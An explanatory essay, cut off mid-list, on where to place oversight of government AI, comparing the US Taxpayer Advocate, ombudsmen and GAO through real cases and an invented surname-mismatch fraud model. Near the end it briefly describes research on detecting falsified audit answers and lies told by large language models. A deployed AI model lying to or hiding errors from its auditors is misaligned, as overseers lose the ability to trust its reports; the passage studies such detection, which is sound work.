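# Where to place oversight of government AI: inside the agency, with an ombudsman, or with the legislature's auditors

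## Three kinds of oversight office and the government AI they check

Government agencies use artificial intelligence to answer the public's questions, to select people for checks, and to decide claims or prepare decisions for an official to sign. Checking these systems is largely the job of offices older than the technology: advocates inside an agency, ombudsmen outside it, and auditors who answer to the legislature. These offices differ in placement, meaning who appoints the head, who funds the office and whom it reports to. Placement affects what an overseer can find out about a system and what happens when the overseer objects to it.

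In February 2026 Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. IRCC said her duties at work did not match the Canadian experience she claimed, but its letter listed duties that were not hers. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a lawyer's newspaper column that relays the Toronto Star's reporting, recounts that IRCC described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. In the same letter, IRCC disclosed that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified the output.

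Adé's lawyer asked IRCC to reconsider, and it reopened the file. That helped Adé, but it didn't establish what had gone wrong or whether other applicants were affected. Her lawyer thought the software had invented the job description. In remarks that Slashdot reposted in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, he said he would "love to see what the officer saw". IRCC said a human officer had made the decision. Both could be right, since an officer can sign a false summary without noticing. In November 2024, according to the parliamentary record at openparliament.ca (2024), the government had said that IRCC used no external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the department later changed its practice or was using a tool of its own.

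Adé could find the fault because the error was absurd and the department had mentioned AI. An applicant whose summary contained a slightly wrong date would probably blame a careless officer, or never notice. To learn how often the software invents things, someone has to see what officers see across many files and have the authority to ask about it.

### The offices

An embedded advocate works inside the agency it checks and has a duty to take the side of the people the agency deals with. The main example is the US National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Taxpayer Advocate Service* (2022) traces the office to a problem resolution programme that the IRS began in 1977 for taxpayers who had tried the ordinary channels and failed. Two years later the IRS created an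 ombudsman, appointed by its own Commissioner, to run the programme. Congress has since written the office into law and given the Treasury Secretary the power to appoint its head.

An external ombudsman works outside the agency and investigates complaints that it acted unlawfully or unfairly. The model comes from Sweden, whose 1809 constitution provided for parliament to elect an ombudsman to watch over the king's officials and judges. An ombudsman elected by parliament, called a parliamentary ombudsman, is still the strongest form. Many external ombudsmen are not elected by parliament. The Australian government chooses the Commonwealth Ombudsman, and in England a minister recommends the appointment of the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who takes complaints about councils, so both owe their posts to the executive.

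A legislative audit office, known internationally as a supreme audit institution, audits the executive and reports to the legislature. National audit offices began by auditing government accounts. Britain's parliament created its Comptroller and Auditor General in 1866, and the US Congress founded what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 1921. Most national audit offices now also carry out performance audits, in which they measure how well a programme works against stated criteria. An audit of an AI system would normally be a performance audit.

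| | Embedded advocate (US National Taxpayer Advocate) | Parliamentary ombudsman (Sweden) | Legislative audit office (GAO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the IRS Commissioner and the IRS Oversight Board | Parliament, by election | The president, with the Senate's consent, after a commission of Congress suggests names |
| Who pays | The IRS, out of its appropriation for taxpayer service | Parliament | Congress |
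| To whom the office reports | The IRS Commissioner, and Congress directly in two reports a year | Parliament | Congress |
| What starts its work | Taxpayers' requests, referrals from the IRS and from members of Congress, and problems common to many taxpayers | Complaints, inspections, and own-motion investigations, which the ombudsman opens without a complaint | Laws that require an audit, requests from Congress, and its own initiative |
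| What it can order | The IRS to act, or stop acting, in a taxpayer's case, unless the Commissioner or a deputy rescinds the order | No change to a decision; it can criticise officials and prosecute them | No change to a programme; it recommends |

Somewhat surprisingly, the office in the bottom row has the weakest claim to independence but is the only one that can tell an agency what to do in a particular case, through a Taxpayer Assistance Order.

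US inspectors general fall between internal and external oversight. Congress places these auditors and investigators in a department but protects them by statute from its management. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, belongs to the IRS's parent department, the Treasury, and reports to both the Treasury Secretary and Congress. TIGTA is an outsider to an IRS manager, but a taxpayer might reasonably see it as part of the Treasury. According to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), its staff completed 37 audit reports and 900 investigations in the six months to September 2025.

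### The systems

Government AI takes several forms, which leave different kinds of evidence for an overseer. Chatbots and voicebots answer questions in writing or by telephone. A wrong answer comes with no decision letter, so the person who relied on it has nothing to appeal and may discover the mistake only when a bill arrives.

Other models select people for checks. In 2025 the UK tax agency, HM Revenue and Customs, used an automated check to find families who had emigrated, and stopped child benefit for thousands who had not. The travel data was incomplete, and families who had come home by a different route suffered most, according to *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Welfare fraud detection works in much the same way. Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026) describes agencies around the world that have wrongly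 accused thousands of people based on models those people could not examine.

In automated decision-making, software makes or largely determines an official decision, with or without machine learning. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool sorts older people into funding levels for home care after an assessor has interviewed them, and the health department insists that it is a rules-based algorithm and not AI, as Healthed reports in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The label makes no difference to someone who ends up with too little care. It also makes little difference to how faults arise, because errors in translating a statute into code can occur as easily with a simple rule as with a neural network. Gules-Guctas reviewed 71 US court dockets on disability, unemployment and food aid in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* and found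 that outcomes departed from the law when something went wrong in that translation.

Agents, which are software that carries out several steps of a task by itself, can assemble a case for an official by gathering the records, summarising them and drafting the reasons. Canadian immigration officers have long had a simpler forerunner called Chinook, which helps them review applications, organise files and prepare reasons, as Karas and Asadi (2026) explain in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. These tools are difficult to oversee because an official signs the decision, so the record shows that a person made it even when software prepared the case.

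A US pilot that relies on private contractors raises the same difficulty. Since January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, has required advance approval for certain procedures in six states, and the contractors use AI to help review the requests. Tahir (2026) describes in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* how Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road for one back injection because nobody had told him that he now needed approval. A clinician must review every denial, but Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that GAO concluded in May that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the contractors, and that Medicare's managers should have submitted it to Congress first. GAO could not stop the pilot, which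 was still running in November.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) is the source of the usual terms for what prompts an overseer to act. The paper is about the US Congress, which other scholars had accused of neglecting its duty to watch federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's activities, hoping to catch violations and deter others. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to challenge an agency's decisions, and it steps in when somebody raises the alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress was sensible to prefer alarms, because patrols use up time on conduct nobody objects to and, since they only sample, miss violations that did hurt someone.

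The distinction also applies to oversight offices, though few rely on only one method. An ombudsman who waits for complaints depends on alarms, and an audit office with an annual programme patrols. TIGTA does both. It runs a hotline and has sent auditors on 28 unannounced visits to the centres where the IRS helps taxpayers in person. They got no help at nine centres, and at the other 19, eight auditors got inaccurate or incomplete answers to their tax questions. An inspector could test a chatbot the same way, far more cheaply. The National Taxpayer Advocate is supposed to handle both individual cases and faults that affect many people, but relies mostly on alarms. In fiscal year 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service, 78% of the budget went on individual cases and 4.5% on the wider faults.

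Alarms work only if people can tell that an agency has wronged them, and with AI they often can't. IRCC uses automated tools to sort hundreds of thousands of visa applications a year before an officer opens the file. Lawyers say in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that applicants rarely learn how their applications were handled. The records they can request contain no simple note of whether automated sorting was used. Officers had used Chinook since 2018, but most immigration lawyers first heard of it from an affidavit about a student whom IRCC had refused a permit, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*.

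People who don't know about a tool may also complain to the wrong body. The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit* describes a mother of three whose council wrongly cut her benefit, reportedly because of an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions, and then took her to court over £20,000 of rent arrears. Her dispute was with the council, but the algorithm belonged to a central government department, which answers to a different ombudsman.

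The other problem is that a faulty program makes the same mistake in every case that fits, while a careless official's mistakes are scattered. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, sent automated messages to tens of thousands of residents, accusing them of taking benefits wrongfully. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy. In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement over 3,000 false fraud accusations, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). An office that settles such complaints one by one could spend years on them without examining the code.

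Australia's aged care assessment tool drew hundreds of complaints within months of its launch in November 2025, but sources disagree about the scope of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's response. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) describes the inquiry as an investigation into the use of the tool, while HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that the ombudsman was examining the complaints and not the algorithm.

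Patrols have to find a repeated fault only once, but they can miss it because a sample of case files may contain only plausible decisions signed by an official. The inspector also needs access to the data and the code. In the US, the companies that build benefit systems do not have to explain how their products work, as Axios notes in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Many of them treat the information as proprietary. Patrols also follow a timetable. While complaints about the Australian tool accumulated, the Australian National Audit Office had the *Aged Care Single Assessment System* on its list of possible audits.

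A patrol can miss a fault even when it looks at every case. Michigan now has an AI tool that reads food-aid cases before the state pays. Staff can review only a small number by hand, and the health department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool would let them scan every case and focus on the most likely errors. But the state is looking for wrong payments. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) cites the Brookings Institution's point that the federal measure does not count wrongly turning an applicant away as an error. Michigan's error rate last year was nearly 10%, and states above 6% must pay part of the cost of the benefits, so the state has good reason to look hard for wrong payments but little reason to look for wrongful denials. An overseer who used the state's definition of an error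 would also miss the people wrongly turned away.

### The trade-off

Much of this seems to favour placing the overseer inside the agency. Someone there can hear about a tool before the public does, question the staff who run it, and get a case corrected while an outside inquiry is still requesting documents. But insiders face some risks more than outsiders do. They may come to share the outlook of the agency they oversee, which is known as capture. The agency may underfund their office, and people may not believe its findings, even when they are sound.

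In *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, the economist Canice Prendergast describes a choice between internal overseers who lean against the public and external ones who make officials excessively afraid of an investigation. The Taxpayer Advocate Service is an internal overseer, housed in the IRS. In 1997 a national commission on the IRS reported that many in Congress did not regard the Advocate as independent, partly because of that location, in a passage reproduced in the legal history *Evolution of the Office of the Taxpayer Advocate*. Congress responded the next year by barring anyone who had worked for the IRS in the previous two years from the post, but it left the office inside the agency. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the office's budget would have been $274.1 million in fiscal year 2022, instead of $221 million, if it had kept up with inflation since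 2011. The current Advocate, Erin Collins, does criticise the IRS in public. In June 2026, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*, she said that the IRS had mostly done better than expected, but that taxpayers who needed its help "often struggled to get it".

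## How each office takes up a problem and what it can do about it

Suppose a tax agency runs a fraud model on returns before it pays refunds. The model flags wages as possibly made up when the surname on the return differs from the one on the employer's wage record. A woman marries in the autumn and files in February under her new name for a $3,000 refund, but her employer reported her wages under her old name. The agency holds the refund and sends her a letter saying it is reviewing her return. Suppose also that it has done this to 20,000 people who changed their names, all of whom are owed the money.

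The model and the 20,000 are illustrative, but name mismatches do hold up tax returns. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) explains why the IRS cannot post some returns to an account with the example of a newly married woman whose name no longer matches her Social Security number.

### One refund at the Taxpayer Advocate Service

The woman cannot go straight to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which takes cases where the taxpayer faces economic harm or an IRS process has broken down. The IRS normally pays an electronic refund within 21 days, and a delay of more than 30 days beyond that counts as a significant hardship. She would therefore qualify on delay alone after about seven weeks, or sooner if she were about to lose her flat.

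She could apply to the Taxpayer Advocate Service herself or ask her member of Congress to do it. In fiscal year 2025, congressional offices referred 46,099 of the 229,760 cases the service received. A case advocate would then look at her return, her wage record and the IRS's reason for the hold. Case advocates can fix some problems themselves. For the rest, they send the responsible IRS unit an Operations Assistance Request, asking it to act. The service sent more than 223,800 of these that year, nearly one for every case it received. Her advocate would enclose the marriage certificate and ask the unit to check the wages again. If the unit then released the refund, the case would close.

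If the unit refuses or doesn't answer, the case advocate passes the file to the Local Taxpayer Advocate, who runs the local office and has two business days to review it. The Local Taxpayer Advocate can then issue a Taxpayer Assistance Order under section 7811 of the tax code. The IRS's *13.1.20 TAS Taxpayer Assistance Orders (TAOs)* (2025), a chapter of the agency's staff manual, sets five conditions:

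- The taxpayer is suffering a significant hardship, or is about to.
- The hardship results from the way the IRS is administering the tax laws.
- The facts and the law support relief.
- The Taxpayer Advocate Service cannot provide the relief itself.
- The IRS unit disagrees about the remedy or has failed to act.

If an IRS employee has not followed published guidance, the Advocate must weigh these factors in the way most favourable to the taxpayer. That rule helps taxpayers when staff ignore their own manual, but it would probably help less when the agency uses a model whose rules it has never published.

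An order can require the IRS to release property it has seized, to take a lawful action by a set date, or to stop or refrain from one. It cannot decide how much tax someone owes. In the manual's closest example, the IRS wrongly rejected a refund claim as late, and the order would require it to reconsider. In the surname case, the order could make the unit check the woman's wages against her marriage certificate by a set date and reconsider the hold. That would very likely release the money, though the IRS would still make the decision.

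The official who receives the order must comply or appeal in writing, and the service may treat silence as an appeal. The dispute then goes to a more senior advocate and a more senior IRS manager at each step, until the National Taxpayer Advocate raises it with the Deputy Commissioner. The lower steps generally take a week or two each, and the last three allow about 30 days each.

The unit can delay an order in this way but cannot cancel it. The United States Code's *Taxpayer Assistance Orders* (2016) allows only the National Taxpayer Advocate, the IRS Commissioner or the Deputy Commissioner to modify or rescind one, and only after giving the Advocate written reasons. The Advocate has delegated her share of this power to managers in her own office. Until Congress changed the law in 1996, a district director or the head of a service centre could rescind an order, even if their own office had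 caused the problem.

While an appeal is pending, the IRS may not do anything that would prejudice the taxpayer on the point in dispute. This helps someone whose house the IRS is about to sell, but not the woman waiting for her refund, who is harmed by the delay itself.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service rarely issues orders. In fiscal year 2025 it issued 95, about one for every 2,400 cases. The IRS complied with 73 as written and with two more after the service modified them. The service rescinded nine, and 11 were still pending. The service counts the pending orders as noncompliance in its published compliance rate of 79%. Without them, the rate is 89%.

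The small number of orders could mean that the threat of one is usually enough, or that the office is reluctant to use them. The service attributes it to the requests it now sends in bulk, on behalf of many taxpayers at once. Most orders in 2025 seem to have been meant to get a response, since 72% went to the IRS's Taxpayer Services division because it had not acted on an earlier request. An order also can't supply staff, and during the pandemic the service cut back on orders because in most instances the IRS was unable to comply.

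### From one case to the model

Releasing one refund doesn't change the model. For the model to be corrected, someone at the Taxpayer Advocate Service has to notice that many of the people whose refunds are being held have changed their names.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service does find faults this way. It noticed a rise in cases about refunds owed to people who had died, raised it with the IRS, and helped trace it to an error in processing the form that relatives file. These cases fell from 12,230 in fiscal year 2024 to 8,539 in 2025, which the service presents as a success for its advocacy. The 30% drop is much larger than the 10.5% fall in its total caseload. But identity theft cases and amended return cases each fell by about 20% too, so the repair may not explain the whole decline.

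Another fault from the same year is closer to the surname example. Employers who had claimed a pandemic tax credit on time were waiting because IRS records wrongly showed that they had filed after a legal cut-off date. The service met IRS managers regularly until they set up a procedure for processing the claims or refusing them with a right of appeal. An employer would have seen only a delay, but an office with many such cases and regular access to the managers was well placed to find the wrong date in the agency's records.

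In the surname case, the service could send a bulk request covering every affected person it knew about. In 2025 it used such requests for more than 9,200 taxpayers. That would release those people's refunds, but the model would still hold the next batch.

To change the procedure itself, the National Taxpayer Advocate can issue a Taxpayer Advocate Directive, which tells the IRS to alter a process or grant relief to a whole group. A Directive is broader than an Assistance Order and has a different legal basis. According to the IRS's *13.9.1 Procedures for Taxpayer Advocate Directives* (2025), the power comes from an order that IRS Commissioner Charles Rossotti signed in 1998. Congress did not create the power, but in 2019 it set deadlines for the IRS's response.

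The Advocate normally begins by sending a proposed Directive to the head of the responsible division, who has 90 days to answer unless she sets a shorter period. She then has 60 days to accept the answer or say that she will go further. If she issues the Directive, the Deputy Commissioner has up to 90 days to comply, modify it or rescind it, again with written reasons. She then has up to 90 days to appeal to the Commissioner, who has another 90 to respond. These limits add up to 420 days, or about 14 months. In the meantime the division can carry on as before, provided it does nothing that would make later compliance impossible.

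This is slow for a fraud model. If the Advocate spotted the surname fault in March and the IRS took all the time allowed, the model could run through the whole of the next filing season. The Advocate may skip the proposal when a problem is urgent, which would cut the maximum to 270 days and produce a final answer by December. The IRS could still refuse to make the change. In a 2022 Directive, the Advocate told the IRS to use scanning technology on its backlog of paper returns. According to the IRS list of published Directives, the Deputy Commissioners rescinded part of it and modified another part, and she appealed to the Commissioner. In fiscal year 2025 she neither issued nor proposed any Directives.

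Her remaining option is to tell Congress. Each year she sends the two congressional tax committees a report on the ten most serious problems that taxpayers face, without prior review by the IRS, the Treasury or the White House budget office, except to validate statistics. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Fiscal Year 2027 Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) notes that a second report, on her objectives, is due each June and goes to Congress on the same terms. The United States Code's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue; other officials* requires the annual report to identify any Assistance Order that the IRS did not honour in time. The report must also list the problems on which nothing has happened, with the reasons and the official responsible. The Commissioner has three months to respond formally to her recommendations.

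This is an unusual right for someone who reports to the Commissioner, and it sometimes leads to legislation. In late 2025 Congress enacted three of the Advocate's proposals, including one for clearer notices when the IRS corrects an arithmetic mistake on a return. She could use the surname case to ask for a similar law requiring letters about refund holds to give the reason. A person told that her surname did not match her wage record would then know what to send.

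### How many held returns reach the Advocate

All of this depends on enough of the affected people coming forward. In fiscal year 2025 the IRS suspended 33,544,912 individual returns during processing, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. That year the service received 34,517 cases about wage verification holds, which the IRS places on refunds when the income or withholding on a return doesn't match its records. About one suspended return in a thousand may have led to such a case.

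The comparison is too crude to support many conclusions about complaints. More than half of the suspended returns, 17.7 million, had errors or mismatches that stopped the IRS posting them to an account. Another 9 million had arithmetical or transcription errors. Most suspensions caused no significant delay, and many of the taxpayers affected had nothing to complain about. About 3.6 million taxpayers got their refunds late, after an average wait of seven weeks for those who filed electronically and 14 weeks for those who filed on paper.

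A fairer comparison is with the 1,025,132 returns that the IRS's fraud filters stopped for reasons other than identity theft, since that programme includes wage verification holds. That gives about one case for every 30 returns. The comparison is imperfect because some people who came to the Advocate in 2025 had been waiting since 2024.

The ratio of cases to stopped returns was far lower for suspected identity theft. The IRS stopped 2,914,180 returns on that ground, and the Advocate received 7,252 cases from people who had to verify their identity before the IRS would release the return, or about one case for every 400 returns stopped. Perhaps most people verified their identity and got their money, or perhaps many gave up. The number of complaints is consistent with either explanation, so it does not show how often a filter is wrong.

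But an overseer doesn't need many complaints to find a fault. If one in 30 of the 20,000 people in the invented example went to the Advocate, there would be about 670 cases. That would be enough to find the fault, but only 2% of the wage verification caseload. If the cases were spread evenly over the 75 local offices that used to take in written requests, each office would get about nine, and a case advocate might see one or two in a season. Whether anyone connected the cases would depend on whether the case system recorded each person's name change or only the wage verification hold. In August 2025 the service began sending all written requests to one central point and moved to a new case system, which should make such patterns easier to see.

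Some of the 670 would also come through congressional offices. Members' offices referred 11,048 of the wage verification cases in 2025, nearly a third of the total, and wage verification was their most common reason for contacting the Advocate. A few of their caseworkers might notice the surnames before anyone at the IRS did.

### The same refund before an ombudsman

The US has no general federal ombudsman, so for this part of the example, suppose the tax agency answers to an external ombudsman like the one in New South Wales, Australia. The NSW Ombudsman's *Casebook January 2026* (2026) describes the procedure. Anyone who thinks a public body has treated them unfairly can complain, and the ombudsman can also open an investigation on its own initiative. Most complaints never become investigations, because staff first try to settle them by making inquiries or bringing the two sides together.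 Between July and December 2025, the office received 8,492 complaints it could act on and finished four formal investigations.

The ombudsman would therefore probably call the agency on behalf of the woman with the held refund. The agency might well release the money, since that would be easier than arguing, but the ombudsman could not order it to. Even if the agency paid, the ombudsman might close the file without anyone asking why the model had stopped her return.

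A formal investigation goes much further. The ombudsman has powers similar to those of a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, and can require the agency to hand over documents or explain in writing what it did. In the surname case, the explanation could cover how the model selects returns and how often staff overrule it. The agency and any individuals the ombudsman is considering criticising can respond before the report becomes final. The report then goes to the agency and the responsible minister. It may recommend that the agency reconsider a decision, change a rule, or pay compensation, but its recommendations are not binding. If the agency does too little, the ombudsman can report the matter to parliament.

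The ombudsman can also apply a broader standard than the Advocate does when she issues an Assistance Order, which needs facts and law that support relief. The ombudsman in New South Wales can find fault with lawful conduct if the law or practice behind it was unreasonable, and can criticise an agency for failing to give reasons when it should have. An agency would therefore not have answered the woman's complaint by saying it had the right to hold suspicious refunds. The ombudsman could also have made a separate finding about the letter that told her nothing.

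One of the four investigations shows how an ombudsman handles a fault that affects thousands of people. From about 2019, Concord Hospital in Sydney built up a backlog of about 50,000 medical images, mostly X-rays, that no specialist had reported on. The ombudsman learned of it from a doctor who made a protected disclosure. The health district had tried to recruit radiologists and had taken some other limited steps, but the ombudsman found that, with ample warning since 2019, it should have intervened sooner and more strongly. In September 2025 the ombudsman called the district's conduct unreasonable and wrong. By then the district had largely cleared the backlog with help from private firms it hired in 2023, so the ombudsman recommended a contingency plan in case the firms stopped.

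Staff had made protected disclosures in all four of the investigations. For problems with AI, such disclosures may be more useful to an ombudsman than public complaints, because the people affected may not be able to see the problem. A radiologist might know that nobody has read a patient's X-ray, and a data analyst might know how a model used a taxpayer's surname, but the patient and the taxpayer would not.

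The New South Wales procedure is weak on publicity. The ombudsman publishes an investigation report only by presenting a special report to parliament, and none of the four investigations led to one. The twice-yearly casebook gives summaries. If the surname investigation also ended without a special report, the agency would know exactly what it had done wrong, but most of the 20,000 people might never hear of the finding.

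### The same refund before an auditor

GAO would not take up the woman's case, because it does not settle individuals' disputes with agencies. When members of Congress ask for an audit, GAO gives priority to congressional leaders and senior committee members. So it might learn of the surname fault through congressional caseworkers, if the members they work for sat on the right committee. Otherwise it could find the fault by chance during an audit of refund fraud.

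The auditors next decide what to measure and what standard to measure it against. Under the US government's auditing standards, a full finding has four parts: the criterion (what should be happening), the condition (what is happening), the cause and the effect. The criterion might be a legal duty, the agency's own target, or a recognised standard of good management. The choice of criterion can determine which problems the auditors find. If they ask whether the model stops fraud at a reasonable cost, they could overlook 20,000 wrongly held refunds as part of an acceptable error rate, much as Michigan's food-aid figures leave out wrongful denials. If they ask whether the agency checks its errors for patterns, they should find the pattern in the surnames.

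Auditors then do fieldwork, which includes interviews, document reviews, and tests of data or case files. At this stage they could see more than an ombudsman or an overseer inside the agency, though a sample might not be enough. A random sample of 400 from a million returns held as suspicious would include about eight from people with changed surnames, and an auditor might read those as eight separate clerical errors. With the whole dataset and a record of who had changed their name, the auditor could compare the error rate for all 20,000 of those people with the rate for everyone else. Obtaining and understanding such data is a separate problem.

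GAO then sends the agency a draft, normally gives it no more than 30 days to comment, and prints the agency's reply in the final report. Most GAO reports are public. A committee may hold a hearing and ask the Commissioner why the model treats marriage as a sign of fraud, but it doesn't have to. Within 180 days the agency must tell Congress in writing what it has done about the recommendations, and GAO keeps checking on them for years.

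An audit like this often takes a year or more. The woman would have received her refund, or given up on it, long before the audit ended. GAO could not release refunds or correct the model, but it could show Congress, with evidence, how many people the fault had affected and what caused it. The Advocate's 670 cases would not establish how many people were affected, because they include only people who asked for help.

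In all three procedures, the agency itself would have to correct the model. The offices differ in how awkward they can make a refusal. If the agency refuses the Advocate, a senior official has to give written reasons, and the refusal may appear in a report to Congress. An agency that refuses an ombudsman risks a special report to parliament, and one that refuses GAO has to explain itself in writing to Congress and may face questions at a hearing.

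### What agencies do with the advice

All three kinds of office publish figures on how often agencies take their advice, and it is tempting to rank the offices by them.

| | What the office counted | Result | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Taxpayer Advocate | 64 recommendations to the IRS in the 2025 annual report | The IRS agreed to 47 (73%), in full or in part, by June 2026 | The IRS, in its formal response |
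| NSW Ombudsman | 14 recommendations from investigations finished in the second half of 2025 | Agencies accepted 6 in full and had not yet replied on 8 | The agencies at first; the ombudsman then monitors progress |
| GAO | Recommendations it made four years earlier | Agencies have usually implemented between 70% and 80% | GAO, after checking what the agency did |

The Advocate's 73% and GAO's 70% to 80% measure different things. The Advocate's figure is the share of recommendations that the IRS, within months of receiving them, agreed to carry out in full or in part. It doesn't show whether the IRS then did so. GAO's figure is the share that agencies had carried out after four years, a period GAO chose because agencies seldom carry out recommendations they have left for longer. An agency that agreed to every recommendation but carried out only half would score 100% on the Advocate's measure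 and 50% on GAO's.

The difficulty with the ombudsman is that agencies take time to answer. They had accepted six of its 14 recommendations (43%) and rejected none, and the other eight were still unanswered. The acceptance rate among answered recommendations was therefore 100%, but both percentages rest on so few cases that a single reply could shift them noticeably.

The Advocate's rate also swings from year to year. The IRS agreed to 38 of her 46 recommendations from 2022, or 83%, according to the Taxpayer Advocacy Panel, a federal advisory committee that her office oversees. The Panel's *National Taxpayer Advocate releases the FY 2026 objectives report* (2025) puts the rate at 55% for the 2024 recommendations, and the Panel gives 73% for 2025. The rate fell in 2024 mainly because the Advocate made many more recommendations, 77 in all. The number the IRS agreed to rose over the three sets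 of recommendations, from 38 to 42 to 47.

An overseer can improve its success rate by asking for less, or by asking for things the agency already meant to do. A vaguely worded recommendation can also count as implemented without fixing the problem. If the Advocate or GAO recommended that the agency "review" how its fraud model treats changes of surname, the agency could agree, carry out the review, decide that the model was good enough, and count as having implemented the recommendation in full. It would still hold the refund of the next person who married and filed under a new name. The agency would be less likely to accept a recommendation to stop holding refunds because of a surname mismatch, but anyone could check whether it had done so.

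## What each office can see and understand of an AI system

Before an overseer can tell a tax agency to stop holding refunds over a surname mismatch, it has to find out that the mismatch is causing the holds. It could learn this from the live system's answers, from records of past decisions, from documents and staff, or from the model, its code and its training data. Few overseers have access to all of these, and each source reveals different faults.

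### What each kind of evidence reveals

Researchers usually classify an auditor's access by how much of a system the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds. Black-box access lets an auditor put questions to a system and read the answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect its inner workings, including the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The paper is mainly about AI companies' models and says little about records of individual decisions, which may be the most useful evidence in government.

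Testing the live system requires the least access. An auditor could send the fraud model pairs of tax returns that are identical, except that one return in each pair has a surname that doesn't match the employer's wage record. If the model holds the mismatched return and releases the other, the auditor has found the fault without reading any code. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least this much access. The results show how the system would behave in practice, and the auditor can test situations that haven't come up yet.

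Tests can prove that a system has a fault, but not that it has none. An auditor who didn't think of marriage, for example, would not have tested a change of surname. Testing today's chatbot also can't establish what it told a taxpayer last March. And an agency that knows the test cases can prepare for them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which draws lessons for AI from audits in other fields, cites a study of 205 English hospitals that patients found cleaner during inspections. An auditor can test a public chatbot without warning anyone, but to test a fraud model, the auditor would have to file fake returns or ask the agency to run the test and report the results.

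In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated an auditor who has to rely on reported results. They trained 1,500 small classifiers (models that sort cases into groups) and falsified half the reported answers by substituting the answer to a different case. A detector for the false answers did no better than chance when it saw only yes-or-no answers, however many it saw. When it could also see the model's raw scores and internal calculations, it improved, but only to an average of about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So auditors who suspect an agency of doctoring its answers should run the tests themselves if at all possible.

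Records of past decisions are better than access to a model's internals for finding out which people a system treats badly. Goyal and colleagues also measured how well an auditor could estimate the gap between a model's treatment of two groups. For all but the smaller detectors, raising the number of answers from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The classifiers were tiny and their data artificial, so the figures won't carry over to a tax agency, but the explanation probably will. Unequal treatment is a difference between two averages of what the model decides, so the decisions already contain the evidence. An outside office with a full set of decisions could find the surname fault without seeing the model.

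But overseers can examine only the records an agency has kept. Kémy Adé's lawyer wanted to see what the Canadian immigration officer saw, and no overseer can do that if a department discards the summaries its software writes. Uncorrected mistakes can also stay hidden in the records. If the newly married woman gives up on her refund, her return may stay in the data as a fraud that was stopped.

Documents and staff can explain why a system does what it does. A design note might show that the surname rule was meant to catch invented jobs, and a tester might remember warning that it would catch newlyweds too. That evidence would support a finding about management, not just about a technical error. Casper and colleagues say that knowing which shortcuts a developer took and what its own tests found also helps an auditor decide what to test next. But managers may choose which documents and staff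 an auditor sees. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of audits in which the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations, partly because management had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

The model, its code and its training data can reveal the cause directly. For a rules-based tool like the one that sorts older Australians into levels of home care, reading the code may be enough to find it. A machine-learning model is harder to read, and its training data may reveal more than its weights. If fraud investigators had always scrutinized mismatched surnames, many of their past cases would involve them, and the model would have learned to flag them too.

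More access to a model's internals doesn't always help much. When Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies told by four large language models, access to one internal layer raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With the most data and full access, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds.

### What the law entitles each office to see

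The National Taxpayer Advocate has an advantage in access to tax records. Section 6103 of the tax code generally forbids disclosing tax returns, but it allows Treasury employees, including the Advocate's staff, to see them without a written request when their duties require it. A case advocate can look up the married woman's return on the day she calls.

Beyond the returns themselves, the Advocate's rights are surprisingly vague. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Clarify That the National Taxpayer Advocate May Hire Legal Counsel*, part of the Advocate's 2025 list of proposed laws, acknowledges that she generally has significant access to IRS systems and data. But the IRS has sometimes refused her:

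- the audit files of taxpayers whose cases her office was handling
- entry to meetings with those taxpayers, even when they had asked for her staff to attend
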